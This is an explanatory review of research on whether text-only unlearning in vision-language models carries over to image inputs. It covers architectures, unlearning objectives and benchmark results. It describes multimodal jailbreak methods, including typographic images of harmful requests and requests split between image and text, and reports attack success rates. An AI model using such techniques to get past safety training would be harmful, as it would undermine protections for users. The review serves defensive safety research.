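# Whether text-only unlearning transfers to image inputs in vision-language models

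## How a vision-language model takes in images, and what unlearning changes

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can answer written questions in text, with or without an accompanying image. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a model without retraining it from scratch. Its targets include private facts about people, copyrighted material and instructions for doing harm. Most unlearning methods come from work on text-only models, and most of the available training examples are also text.

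A user can ask a vision-language model where Taylor Swift was born by typing "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?" or by uploading a photograph of her and asking for the place of birth of the person in the image. The answer to both questions is West Reading, Pennsylvania. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this pair in UNLINK-VL, their benchmark of real-world facts, in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* If a company trains the model on text until it no longer answers the typed question, will the model still answer the one with the photograph?

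Whether text-only unlearning transfers to images matters in practice because someone who wants a fact deleted may identify it by name, while later users ask about it with a picture. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also stresses the security risk that an attacker who gets a refusal in text may try the same request as an image. In published results, forgetting trained on text often carries over to images when the target is harmful advice, but mostly does not when it is a fact about a real person or thing.

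### The path of an image through the model

The image encoder is a network that has usually learned beforehand from captioned pictures. It cuts an image into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. The language model works on vectors as well: it turns every word or piece of a word into one, called an embedding, and predicts the next word from those before it. But the encoder's vectors have a different length from the embeddings, and the language model can do nothing with them as they stand. A third part, the connector, converts them. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the whole path in three steps:

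$$e_I = \mathcal{V}(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = \mathcal{P}(e_I), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{L}(e_T, e_{IT})$$

The encoder $\mathcal{V}$ turns the image $x_I$ into image vectors $e_I$. The connector $\mathcal{P}$ projects these into the text embedding space, producing $e_{IT}$. The language model $\mathcal{L}$ takes $e_{IT}$ and the question's embeddings $e_T$ and generates the answer $y_T$.

A typed question doesn't pass through the encoder or the connector, so text-only unlearning doesn't train either one. Chakraborty and colleagues also kept both frozen, even in the runs that trained on images. After text-only unlearning, a photograph of Taylor Swift therefore produces exactly the same vectors as before. If the model now fails to answer a question about the photograph, the cause is a change in how the language model processes those vectors.

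LLaVA, an openly available model, has the simplest connector of the models in the unlearning studies. Its first version used a single linear layer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a small two-layer network, one of several changes that made LLaVA-1.5. According to *Imp* (2024), a paper on compact models with a similar design, the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into a grid of 24 by 24, or 576, vectors. The connector converts each vector to the length of a word embedding, and the model joins all 576 to the embeddings of the question. The language model then processes them in one sequence, handling the image vectors as it handles words. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) calls this layout "fully autoregressive". Training updates first the connector alone and then the connector and language model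 together, so LLaVA's language model has itself learned from images.

InstructBLIP compresses the image much more. Its connector is a Q-Former (Querying Transformer), a network of 188 million parameters that Li, Li and colleagues (2023) designed for an earlier model in *BLIP-2*. The Q-Former has 32 learned vectors, called queries, which collect information from the encoder's output by attention, an operation that blends one set of vectors into another according to how well they match. It outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, whatever the size of the image. One of the encoders that Li and colleagues used produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so the Q-Former's output contains less than a tenth as many numbers. Training pushes the queries to keep what is relevant to the text that accompanies the image, and Li and colleagues call the Q-Former an "information bottleneck". A final linear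 layer converts the 32 vectors to the language model's input size, and the language model receives them in front of the question.

In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the user's question to the Q-Former as well as to the language model. This change matters for transfer between modalities because words and image now mix in the connector, before they reach the language model. The same photograph yields different vectors depending on whether the question concerns the person or the dress. The Q-Former adapted to the language model, which stayed frozen throughout this training and has never adapted to pictures.

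IDEFICS feeds the image into extra layers inserted between those of the language model, rather than into the input sequence, a design it takes from Flamingo (2022). *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes these as cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image. Each layer compares a text vector with the keys and adds a blend of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. A learned gate scales how much of the blend is added. *OBELICS* (2023), the paper that introduced IDEFICS, reports one such block every four layers. In the 9-billion-parameter version, these blocks hold 1.4 billion parameters and the language model holds 7 billion. Here too, the language model and the image encoder stayed frozen while the new parts were trained. With no image in the input, the language model runs much as it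 did before.

Newer models vary these designs. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network like LLaVA's. Qwen3-VL's network merges every 2 by 2 block of image vectors into one, and the model also feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. The vision models in the Llama family are closer to IDEFICS. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a cross-attention layer follows every fourth self-attention layer. UNLINK-VL covers one model family of each kind.

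Balaji and colleagues compare LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, reasoning that the connector is the main difference between them because all three build on LLaMA-family language models. The three also have different image encoders, and only LLaVA's language model had been trained on images before the unlearning began.

### What unlearning trains the model to do

Unlearning methods generally use two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should stop answering, and the retain set contains examples on which its behavior should not change. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal formally. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the original data and $D_f$ the forget set within $D$. An unlearned model should be statistically close to the ideal result, $A(D \setminus D_f)$, which is the model trained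 from the start without the forget set.

Few researchers can check this for a large model, because the check requires the retraining they are trying to avoid. For facts about real people, they usually also lack the original documents, so UNLINK-VL had to use a new forget set written from the public database Wikidata. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) drops the comparison with a retrained model. Its goal is only that the model's answer to an undesirable prompt differ as much as possible from the undesirable answer. The forget examples represent a kind of behaviour and need not come from the training data.

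The most direct objective is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded answer more probable, and gradient ascent makes the opposite adjustment on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The quantity to minimise, in the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, is

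$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The logarithm has no lower bound, so training keeps reducing the answer's probability long after the answer has become improbable. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. Forgetting improves briefly, then the model's usefulness drops to zero and it writes gibberish. Yao and colleagues had seen a similar problem in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After about 200 batches, the model still gave harmful answers, even though its loss on harmful examples was above 60, which suggested success. After about 1,000 batches it had stopped, but by then it answered ordinary questions with nonsense too.

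The usual repair adds terms that hold the model in place. Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent with training on random, unrelated answers to the harmful prompts, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model on normal ones. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the random answers with a fixed refusal, "I cannot assist with this", and Balaji and colleagues adopted that version with the same weights:

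$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_h) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_r) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta;\, x_n)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives an answer low probability. The term with the minus sign pushes the model away from the harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful prompt $x_h$. The next term pulls it towards the refusal $y_r$. The last term measures how far the model's word probabilities on a normal prompt $x_n$ have moved from those of a frozen copy of the old model. In text-only unlearning, none of these three terms includes an image.

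Yao and colleagues warn that if the normal examples differ in format from the forget examples, such as book text versus questions and answers, the model can learn to respond based on the prompt's format alone, without unlearning the concept. This matters for image inputs because attaching an image also changes the prompt's format.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' cure for the collapse. It divides the answer's present probability by its probability in the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and builds the loss on that fraction, $r$:

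$$r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\tfrac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The fraction $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. As $r$ nears zero, so does the loss, and the updates weaken. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO's gradient is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times that of gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 at the start, about 0.18 once the answer is ten times less probable, and about 0.02 once it is a hundred times less probable. With a very small $\beta$, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

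NPO is what remains of an older method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), after one drops the preferred answer. DPO trains on pairs, one answer to favour and one to reject. For unlearning, the makers of UNLINK-VL turn the natural order round, so that a false statement $y^-$ is the favoured answer and the true one $y^+$ the rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

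Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the false statement becomes more probable relative to the true one, so training makes the model favour a different birthplace for Taylor Swift.

Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on a stock reply such as "I don't know". Its loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x)]$, does not include the true answer.

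Studies that unlearn different kinds of content also tend to use different training objectives. Chakraborty and colleagues and Balaji and colleagues work on harmful requests and include a refusal in the loss. UNLINK-VL applies gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal training to facts. When their results differ, the objective may be part of the reason. Another may be how much of the model training can change. Some runs adjust all the weights, while others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

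### Suppression and removal

All these formulas raise or lower the probability of answers, and none acts directly on stored knowledge. A model may therefore stop giving an answer that it still stores. This is suppression, as opposed to removal, which would leave nothing to recover.

Gradient ascent is meant to remove knowledge, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that in practice it works like suppression, with the forget set serving as a signal that triggers the unlearned behaviour. The survey also accepts suppression as good enough for many deployments, as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge in expected use. For a vision-language model, expected use surely includes being shown a photograph of a famous person.

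*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes the distinction in terms of information. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, such as the correct answer to a question. How much of $S$ an observer can learn from the output depends on the decoder, the stage that turns internal states into words, and can be very small if the decoder is insensitive to $S$. The amount that remains in the internal states depends on the earlier layers and stays above zero whatever the decoder does. A model can therefore fail to output a person's birthplace even though its internal states still contain it.

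How a model responds after unlearning depends on the method. According to *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), methods that lower the probability of the true answer lead the model to make up a plausible false one, while refusal-based methods leave the target knowledge in place.

The image question can therefore also help test whether text-only unlearning removed the birthplace or only suppressed it. A correct answer to the photograph proves that the fact was still in the model, because a photograph could not restore a fact that had been removed. If the model fails to answer, that is much weaker evidence of removal, because the suppression may be broad enough to cover both text and image questions.

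### Four settings for training and testing

To test transfer properly, researchers have to vary the modality of the unlearning data and the modality of the test question separately. Each can be text only (T) or text with an image (M), which gives four combinations.

| Setting | The model unlearns from | The test question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| T→T | "Taylor Swift was born in West Reading" | names her | whether text unlearning worked at all |
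| T→M | the same sentence | shows her photograph | transfer from text to images |
| M→T | her photograph, with the same sentence about "the person in the picture" | names her | transfer from images to text |
| M→M | the photograph and that sentence | shows another photograph of her | whether image unlearning worked at all |

M always includes words. In UNLINK-VL, the photograph replaces only the name. The relation being asked about (place of birth) and the answer are the same in both versions.

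A model may start with different accuracy on text and image questions, so forgetting is measured as relative forgetting, the fall in accuracy on the forget set divided by the accuracy before unlearning. Suppose text-only unlearning lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% on text questions and from 80% to 64% on image questions. Relative forgetting is then 50% for text and 20% for images, and the transfer penalty, the difference between them, is 30 percentage points. For harmful requests, the measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a word list, a classifier or people.

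The letter M also covers two different tasks, recognising what a photograph shows and reading text in an image. To exploit the second, an attacker types a harmful request, saves it as an image and uploads it. Balaji and colleagues use these images, known as typographic attacks, to measure transfer from text to images and, in other visual styles, to try to recover what the model had unlearned. Such an image can contain the whole request, and once the model has read it, the content is the same string of words that the unlearning data contained. A photograph of Taylor Swift, by contrast, supplies only the subject of a question, without her name. Good results with images of text are therefore only weak evidence that unlearning transfers to photographs.

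Unlearning harmful behaviour should also affect prompts outside the forget set, whereas unlearning a fact should leave related facts intact. Yao and colleagues want the effect to spread to new harmful prompts, and within text it did. With gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 54% to 2% on the prompts used for unlearning and from 51.5% to 1% on new ones. Forgetting where Taylor Swift was born, by contrast, should not affect what the model knows about other singers' birthplaces, and UNLINK-VL counts the loss of related facts as damage.

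A model can deal with harmful requests by learning to recognize them as a category and refusing them all. Yao and colleagues explain their results on misleading questions similarly, saying that the model only has to classify which questions to answer. But a question about one singer's birthplace differs from the same question about another singer only in who the singer is, and that is the one part that changes form when a photograph replaces the name.

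### Why forgetting might carry over, and why it might not

Chakraborty and colleagues base their argument on the models' architecture. They write that "all inputs are ultimately fused into the language space", whatever the combination, and that the same language model produces every answer. They call language the information bottleneck. If developers train the language model not to produce harmful content, it should matter little whether a request arrives as text or as an image. Developers could then do without paired images and text, which are laborious to collect and never cover every combination an attacker might try.

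The argument for transfer is stronger when unlearning acts on the answer itself than when it acts on the link between a question and an answer. A text-only forget set pairs the name Taylor Swift with a statement about her, and the easiest way to satisfy the loss may be to break the step from that name to that statement. A photograph contains no name, and although training made LLaVA's 576 image vectors useful to the language model, it did not make any of them equal to the embeddings of "Taylor" and "Swift".

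The model must connect those vectors to West Reading. Unlearning carries over to the photograph if the image activates the same internal representation of the person as the name does, and does so before the point that unlearning altered. Otherwise, the model still gives the answer when shown the photograph. Experiments on the inner layers of these models have looked for the place where the image and text routes meet. Both routes pass through the same language model, but they may stay separate inside it, because a network with dozens of layers can have more than one route to the same fact.

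## The first positive result: harmful answers unlearned from text alone

The claim that text-only unlearning can protect a vision-language model against harmful images comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who circulated a first version of their paper in June 2024. The final version, *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024), appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. For this version, they used seven datasets instead of six, added two models, and softened one conclusion, changing "no advantage" to "little advantage" for unlearning with images over text.

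The researchers asked whether text-only unlearning stops a model from answering harmful requests that come with an image, and whether unlearning with images would achieve anything more. Text-only unlearning worked against the attacks they tried. Their conclusion that images are not worth the extra resources has weaker support, because they compared a broad set of harmful texts with a narrow set of harmful images.

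### How they trained and tested the models

Chakraborty and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on the language model Vicuna-7B, and LLaVA-1.6-7B, which is built on Mistral-7B. For text-only unlearning, they used the same method and datasets that Yao and colleagues had applied to text-only language models. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains questions with harmful answers. The normal examples came from TruthfulQA, whose questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The loss had the three terms set out above, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.

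PKU-SafeRLHF is a broad dataset. The paper the researchers cite for it, *BeaverTails* (2023), describes answers that annotators checked against 14 categories of harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a related dataset, reports that BeaverTails contains more than 300,000 annotated question-answer pairs.

The training took little compute. It ran for 1,000 steps in batches of two, on a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, and changed only LoRA matrices attached to the query and value projections in the language model's attention layers.

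For comparison, they trained three more versions of each model on images, again updating only the language model:

- Image unlearning used the same three-term loss. The harmful examples came from FigStep, in which each image shows a written request as the heading of an empty numbered list and the text asks the model to fill in the list. The normal examples were photographs with short questions, from a set called VQA-v2.
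- Fine-tuning on FigStep used the same images without gradient ascent. The model simply learned to give the refusal to harmful prompts and the original model's answers to normal ones.
- Fine-tuning on JailBreakV worked the same way, with a far more varied set of harmful prompts.

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns 2,000 harmful questions under 16 safety policies into 28,000 attacks. Of these, 20,000 use written tricks that had worked on text-only models, each paired with an image that may be blank, random noise, a photograph or a generated picture. The other 8,000 put the harmful content in the image, some of them in the style of FigStep, which has 500 requests on 10 topics.

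The researchers tested on two sets of image prompts. The first was miniJailBreakV, a subset they kept out of training. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 280 items. The second, Jailbreak in Pieces, splits the request between text and image. The text refers to objects without naming them, and the image shows those objects, for example weapons or drugs. The researchers did not train any of the versions on this set.

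The researchers measured the attack success rate in three ways. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify content, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot assist". Three volunteers rated a small sample of answers without knowing which model had written each one.

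### The fall in harmful answers

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in percent, measured first by the classifier and then by the word list. The written requests are test questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, without images.

| Model and training | Written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**, original | 16.2 / 48.4 | 75.7 / 91.0 | 37.5 / 66.4 |
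| Text-only unlearning | 6.0 / 3.6 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 1.8 / 5.1 |
| Image unlearning (FigStep) | 11.1 / 31.6 | 28.5 / 43.8 | 21.0 / 33.4 |
| Fine-tuning (FigStep) | 15.1 / 43.3 | 61.1 / 89.6 | 38.2 / 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning (JailBreakV) | 9.8 / 24.4 | 7.9 / 8.3 | 6.8 / 0.0 |
| **LLaVA-1.6-7B**, original | 12.2 / 47.6 | 54.9 / 68.1 | 40.7 / 64.6 |
| Text-only unlearning | 5.9 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 4.9 |
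| Image unlearning (FigStep) | 10.1 / 29.7 | 26.8 / 40.3 | 20.0 / 32.1 |
| Fine-tuning (FigStep) | 11.5 / 41.6 | 53.3 / 64.4 | 39.2 / 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning (JailBreakV) | 7.6 / 22.9 | 4.9 / 7.5 | 5.3 / 0.0 |

The reduction in harmful answers from text-only unlearning transferred almost fully to image inputs. Before unlearning, the classifier labelled LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe for about one in six written requests and three in four of the image prompts in Jailbreak in Pieces. After unlearning, the rates were 6.0% and 7.5%. Measured by the word list, the attack success rate fell by 93% of its starting value on written requests and by 91% on Jailbreak in Pieces.

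Both automatic measures have known faults. Chakraborty and colleagues found that an unlearned model sometimes repeats the request in an image and then stops, and that Llama Guard counts this as harmful. The word list misses refusals in unusual wording and gives better scores to models trained on the phrases it contains. After fine-tuning on JailBreakV, LLaVA-1.5 scored a perfect 0.0% on miniJailBreakV by the word list, but Llama Guard still flagged 6.8% of its answers.

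The volunteers' ratings agree with the main result. Volunteers judged 92% of the original LLaVA-1.5's answers to Jailbreak in Pieces harmful, and 7.7% after text-only unlearning. On FigStep, the rate fell from 53.8% to 5.7%, so the effect extended to images of text as well as pictures of objects. But each volunteer rated only 252 answers across five versions of the model and three test sets, or about 17 per combination, so a single answer shifts a rate by about six points. The sample is large enough to confirm the fall from 92% to 7.7%, but too small to rank the better methods.

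The published appendix adds two models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, text-only unlearning cut the classifier's rate on Jailbreak in Pieces from 66.0% to 2.8%. In InstructBLIP-7B, which has a different connector, the rate fell from 31.0% to 4.7%. Balaji and colleagues later extended the test to three designs, using the same loss and training settings.

The test sets make the result look somewhat more general than it is. Luo and colleagues took some of their harmful questions from BeaverTails, so part of miniJailBreakV may resemble the text that the model had unlearned. Hu and colleagues found a broader problem in JailBreakV and several similar sets, called visual leakage, in which the text of a prompt often reveals what is harmful in the image. They did not measure Jailbreak in Pieces, but its text does not name the dangerous object, so it is the better evidence for transfer here.

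### Cost and side effects

Text-only unlearning of LLaVA-1.5 took 2.2 hours on a single Nvidia L4 graphics card. Image unlearning took 14.7 hours, and the two fine-tuning runs took about 14 hours each. Longer inputs probably account for much of the difference, since each image adds 576 vectors to the handful that make up a typed question. These times don't include collecting the harmful images.

The models' accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs barely changed. On VQA-v2, it went from 68.2% to 68.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.7% to 75.5% for LLaVA-1.6. VQA-v2 only asks for a word or a short phrase, so a model could do well on it and still have trouble writing a paragraph. The researchers scored longer answers with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. LLaVA-1.5's score dropped from 0.49 to 0.31 on TruthfulQA test questions and from −0.31 to −0.48 on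 longer instructions with images. LLaVA-1.6's score dropped little or not at all on either.

The damage in these runs was mild, possibly because the training was light. When Hu and colleagues repeated the text-only method but updated all the weights, the model scored zero on two tests of general ability.

### Why a change in the answer could reach images

If the language model is a bottleneck, as Chakraborty and colleagues argue, unlearning can change what it writes in a harmful context, whatever the input was. Their loss function shows how this could work. For an answer of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

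$$l(x_T, x_I, y_T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\left(y_{T_i} \mid y_{T_{1:i-1}},\, x_T,\, x_I\right)$$

Each term depends on the typed question $x_T$, the image $x_I$ and the part of the answer that the model has already written, $y_{T_{1:i-1}}$. Text-only unlearning leaves $x_I$ empty. Gradient ascent then makes each word of a harmful answer less probable given the harmful question and the words before it. By the tenth word, the context includes nine words of harmful answer, which are the same text whether the request was typed or came as a photograph. So even if the model fails to recognise a harmful request in an image and begins to comply, it soon reaches a context much like those in which it has learned to stop.

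A model trained only on refusals never practises abandoning a harmful answer halfway, because each refusal starts with the first word. Once it has written a few harmful words, it continues the answer as it would any other text. The researchers call this context contamination. They also suspect that fine-tuning changes the model's predictions so abruptly that the model memorises the training prompts instead of learning a general rule.

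Sample answers in the paper fit this account. In one, the unlearned model starts to explain how to make the objects in a picture, then refuses within the same sentence, while the fine-tuned model goes on to give instructions. But these are a few chosen examples. The researchers did not count how often a model breaks off midway, or look inside it to see where the change took place. They offer the explanation about memorising as a hypothesis.

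Their own results also limit how much gradient ascent can explain. When LLaVA-1.5 was fine-tuned on JailBreakV only to refuse, the classifier flagged 7.9% of its answers on Jailbreak in Pieces as harmful, compared with 7.5% after text-only unlearning. Refusal training alone can evidently generalise to a new set of image attacks if the training prompts are varied enough.

If the account is right, it applies best to harmful instructions, which are long and recognisable early on. The name of a birthplace takes only two or three tokens, so the model has little chance to detect what it is generating and change its output.

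### Broad text against narrow images

The abstract of the published paper says that unlearning with a multimodal dataset "offers no potential benefits". The evidence is the gap between text-only unlearning and image unlearning on FigStep, 7.5% against 28.5% for LLaVA-1.5 on Jailbreak in Pieces. Arranging the classifier's results by training data and method shows which comparisons are missing:

| Training data | Unlearning | Refusal fine-tuning |
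|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: broad, text only | 7.5% | not run |
| FigStep: narrow, images of text | 28.5% | 61.1% |
| JailBreakV: varied, text with images | not run | 7.9% |

The FigStep row compares the methods fairly because both use the same data, and there unlearning clearly beats fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning column, with the method held fixed, switching from FigStep to JailBreakV cuts the rate from 61.1% to 7.9%, even though both sets include images. In the unlearning column, both the modality and the breadth of the data change, so it cannot show which made image unlearning worse, but the fine-tuning column suggests that breadth was a large part of it.

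The researchers could have isolated the effect of modality by running image unlearning on JailBreakV, or text-only unlearning on the 500 FigStep requests typed out as plain text. If the rate had also stayed near 28% with the typed requests, the images would not have been the cause.

Another problem with using FigStep as a forget set was that it contains requests but no harmful answers, so the researchers used the original LLaVA-1.5's replies as the answers to unlearn. The volunteers judged only 53.8% of such replies harmful. If their small sample is typical, nearly half of the answers to unlearn were harmless, and unlearning them taught the model little about harm.

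The harmful and normal examples in the image run also differed in format. Every harmful example was a picture of a numbered list, while the normal examples were photographs with short questions. A model could do well in training by learning to refuse to fill in lists, the kind of shortcut Yao and colleagues warn about. That would not help when the input is a photograph of a weapon. The text-only run avoided this problem by using questions and answers in both sets.

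The researchers fine-tuned the model on FigStep without holding out any images for testing, because the set is so small. Even on these training images, the fine-tuned model gave answers that the volunteers judged harmful for 30.8% of the images sampled. This run is therefore a poor guide to what training with images can do.

Chakraborty and colleagues concede part of this. They attribute the poorer result of image unlearning to a "lack of data coverage" in the image sets, and list the sets' limited scope as a limitation that could bias the study. They stress in their conclusion that covering many kinds of harm matters more than including images. The JailBreakV result supports that claim, which differs from the one in the abstract. The practical advice to start with text is still sensible if broad collections of harmful text already exist and similarly broad image collections do not.

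In later work, Balaji and colleagues ran image unlearning on JailBreakV, and the classifier's rate for LLaVA-1.5 on other JailBreakV items fell from 51.1% to 2.4%. Image unlearning can therefore work well when the images are varied, though this test used the same kind of attack as the training.

Hu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of modality. They trained models by direct preference optimisation on 30,000 examples with images, and again on the same questions and answers without them. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of safe answers on miniJailBreakV was 97.1% after training with images and 90.1% after training without them. On FigStep's set, the shares were 96.6% and 90.6%. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model, the difference was within half a point on both sets. This was preference training rather than unlearning, but including images improved the older model's results by six or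 seven points on test sets whose text often reveals the harm.

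## Whether the test questions gave away the content of the image

If the text of a prompt already reveals the harmful purpose, a model can refuse without using the image. Hu and colleagues suspected that this was why text-only unlearning had worked so well against image attacks. They checked four common test sets for this problem, then built VLSBench, 2,241 items in which the question sounds harmless and only the image makes it risky. On these items, text-only training still helps, but less than training with images.

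### How much the text reveals

Hu and colleagues define visual leakage with a safety judge $J$, a model that labels a prompt safe or unsafe. An item with text $T$ and image $I$ leaks if

$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

An item is leaky if the judge labels it harmful and gives the same label from the text alone. One such item shows a gambling scene, and its text asks how to set up an online gambling site.

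For each judge, the table gives the percentage of items it called unsafe with the image, then the percentage it also called unsafe from the text alone.

| Test set | Llama Guard 3 Vision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep's set | 54.80 / 54.40 | 75.15 / 70.20 |
| JailBreakV | 65.36 / 65.00 | 89.64 / 86.07 |
| HarmBench (multimodal part) | 30.91 / 30.00 | 56.36 / 52.00 |
| VLSafe | 91.35 / 91.08 | 99.55 / 99.55 |

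By GPT-4o's verdicts, the question gives away the image's content in 92% to 100% of the harmful items in each set. By Llama Guard's verdicts, fewer than 1% of items are harmful only with their image, but a judge that ignored images would produce the same result, and Llama Guard nearly ignores them. When Hu and colleagues later gave both judges 100 unsafe answers to VLSBench questions, Llama Guard caught 5 and GPT-4o caught 84, so GPT-4o's figures are more trustworthy.

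The check is less informative about JailBreakV, which Chakraborty and colleagues used for one of their two main image tests. Hu and colleagues gave the judge the plain harmful question behind each attack, not the attack prompt. These questions are harmful by design, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that move the harmful content into the image.

They did not check Jailbreak in Pieces, the other main test. The sample prompts that Chakraborty and colleagues print suggest that its questions vary in how much they reveal. One asks how to plant the objects in the image on a plane and escape undetected, which is alarming whatever the objects are. Another asks the model to identify the objects and explain how to make each one, which reveals nothing.

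### Building items that do not leak

For some VLSBench items, ChatGPT listed harmful objects and scenes, and GPT-4o wrote an image description and a harmful question for each. For the rest, Hu and colleagues took pictures from existing collections and had Qwen2-VL-72B write the harmful questions. GPT-4o then reworded every question to hide the risk. The researchers discarded questions that were still harmful on their own or had lost their original meaning.

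When an item had only a description, an image generator produced the picture. Qwen2-VL-72B then checked the picture and revised the prompt for up to three rounds. GPT-4o removed pairs that did not match or were not harmful, and people reviewed the rest. About 63% of the final pictures are generated.

In a mild example from Hu and colleagues, the user asks how to create a scenario in which the llama in the picture reacts strongly. One safety-trained model declined to answer because this might distress the animal. Other items involve weapons, drugs or self-harm, but their questions are equally bland.

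GPT-4o sorts the answers into refusals, answers that warn of the risk, and unsafe answers that help without a warning. The safety rate is the share of answers that refuse or warn. On two samples of 200 answers, GPT-4o's safety rates differed from human raters' by 3 and 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is safer.

### Text-only training with and without leakage

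On tests whose questions gave away the image's content, training with images had no consistent advantage. Hu and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained one on text from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples. The other was a published model trained on a similar number of image-text pairs from VLGuard. The text version gave safe answers to 96% of JailBreakV items, 96% of FigStep items and nearly 100% of VLSafe items, compared with 82%, 99% and 96% for the image version. With Qwen2-VL-7B, both versions scored about 99% or higher on all three tests.

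On VLSBench, the two kinds of training came apart. The table gives safety rates in percent.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| Text: safe-unlearning | 11.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Text: fine-tuning | 14.0 | 14.7 | 67.4 |
| Text: DPO | 14.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Images and text: fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.0 | 78.4 |
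| Images and text: DPO | 27.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Images and text: PPO | 35.5 | not reported | not reported |

PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model practises against a scoring model.

Dividing the gain from text fine-tuning by the gain from image fine-tuning shows how much of the benefit text alone provides. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B respectively, this gives

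$$\frac{13.99 - 6.60}{21.26 - 6.60} \approx 50\%, \qquad \frac{67.42 - 13.77}{78.39 - 13.77} \approx 83\%$$

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share is 31%. Leakage had inflated the case for text-only training, but on Qwen2-VL most of the effect survives without it.

VLGuard and PKU-SafeRLHF differ in their questions and answers as well as in modality, so these shares don't isolate the effect of modality. The DPO runs are better matched because they use the same examples with and without images. In these runs, the text version achieved 36% of the image version's gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even this comparison may slightly understate the effect of text training, because a question written to accompany a picture can make much less sense without it.

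A second test, MM-SafetyBench, gives similar proportions. It pairs questions with generated pictures, images of text or both, and Hu and colleagues consider it less prone to leakage. On the generated pictures, text fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety rate from 45% to 67%, and image fine-tuning raised it to 89%. Qwen2-VL-7B's rate rose from 49% to 80% with text and 92% with images. Text fine-tuning therefore achieved 50% of the gain from image fine-tuning for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 73% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

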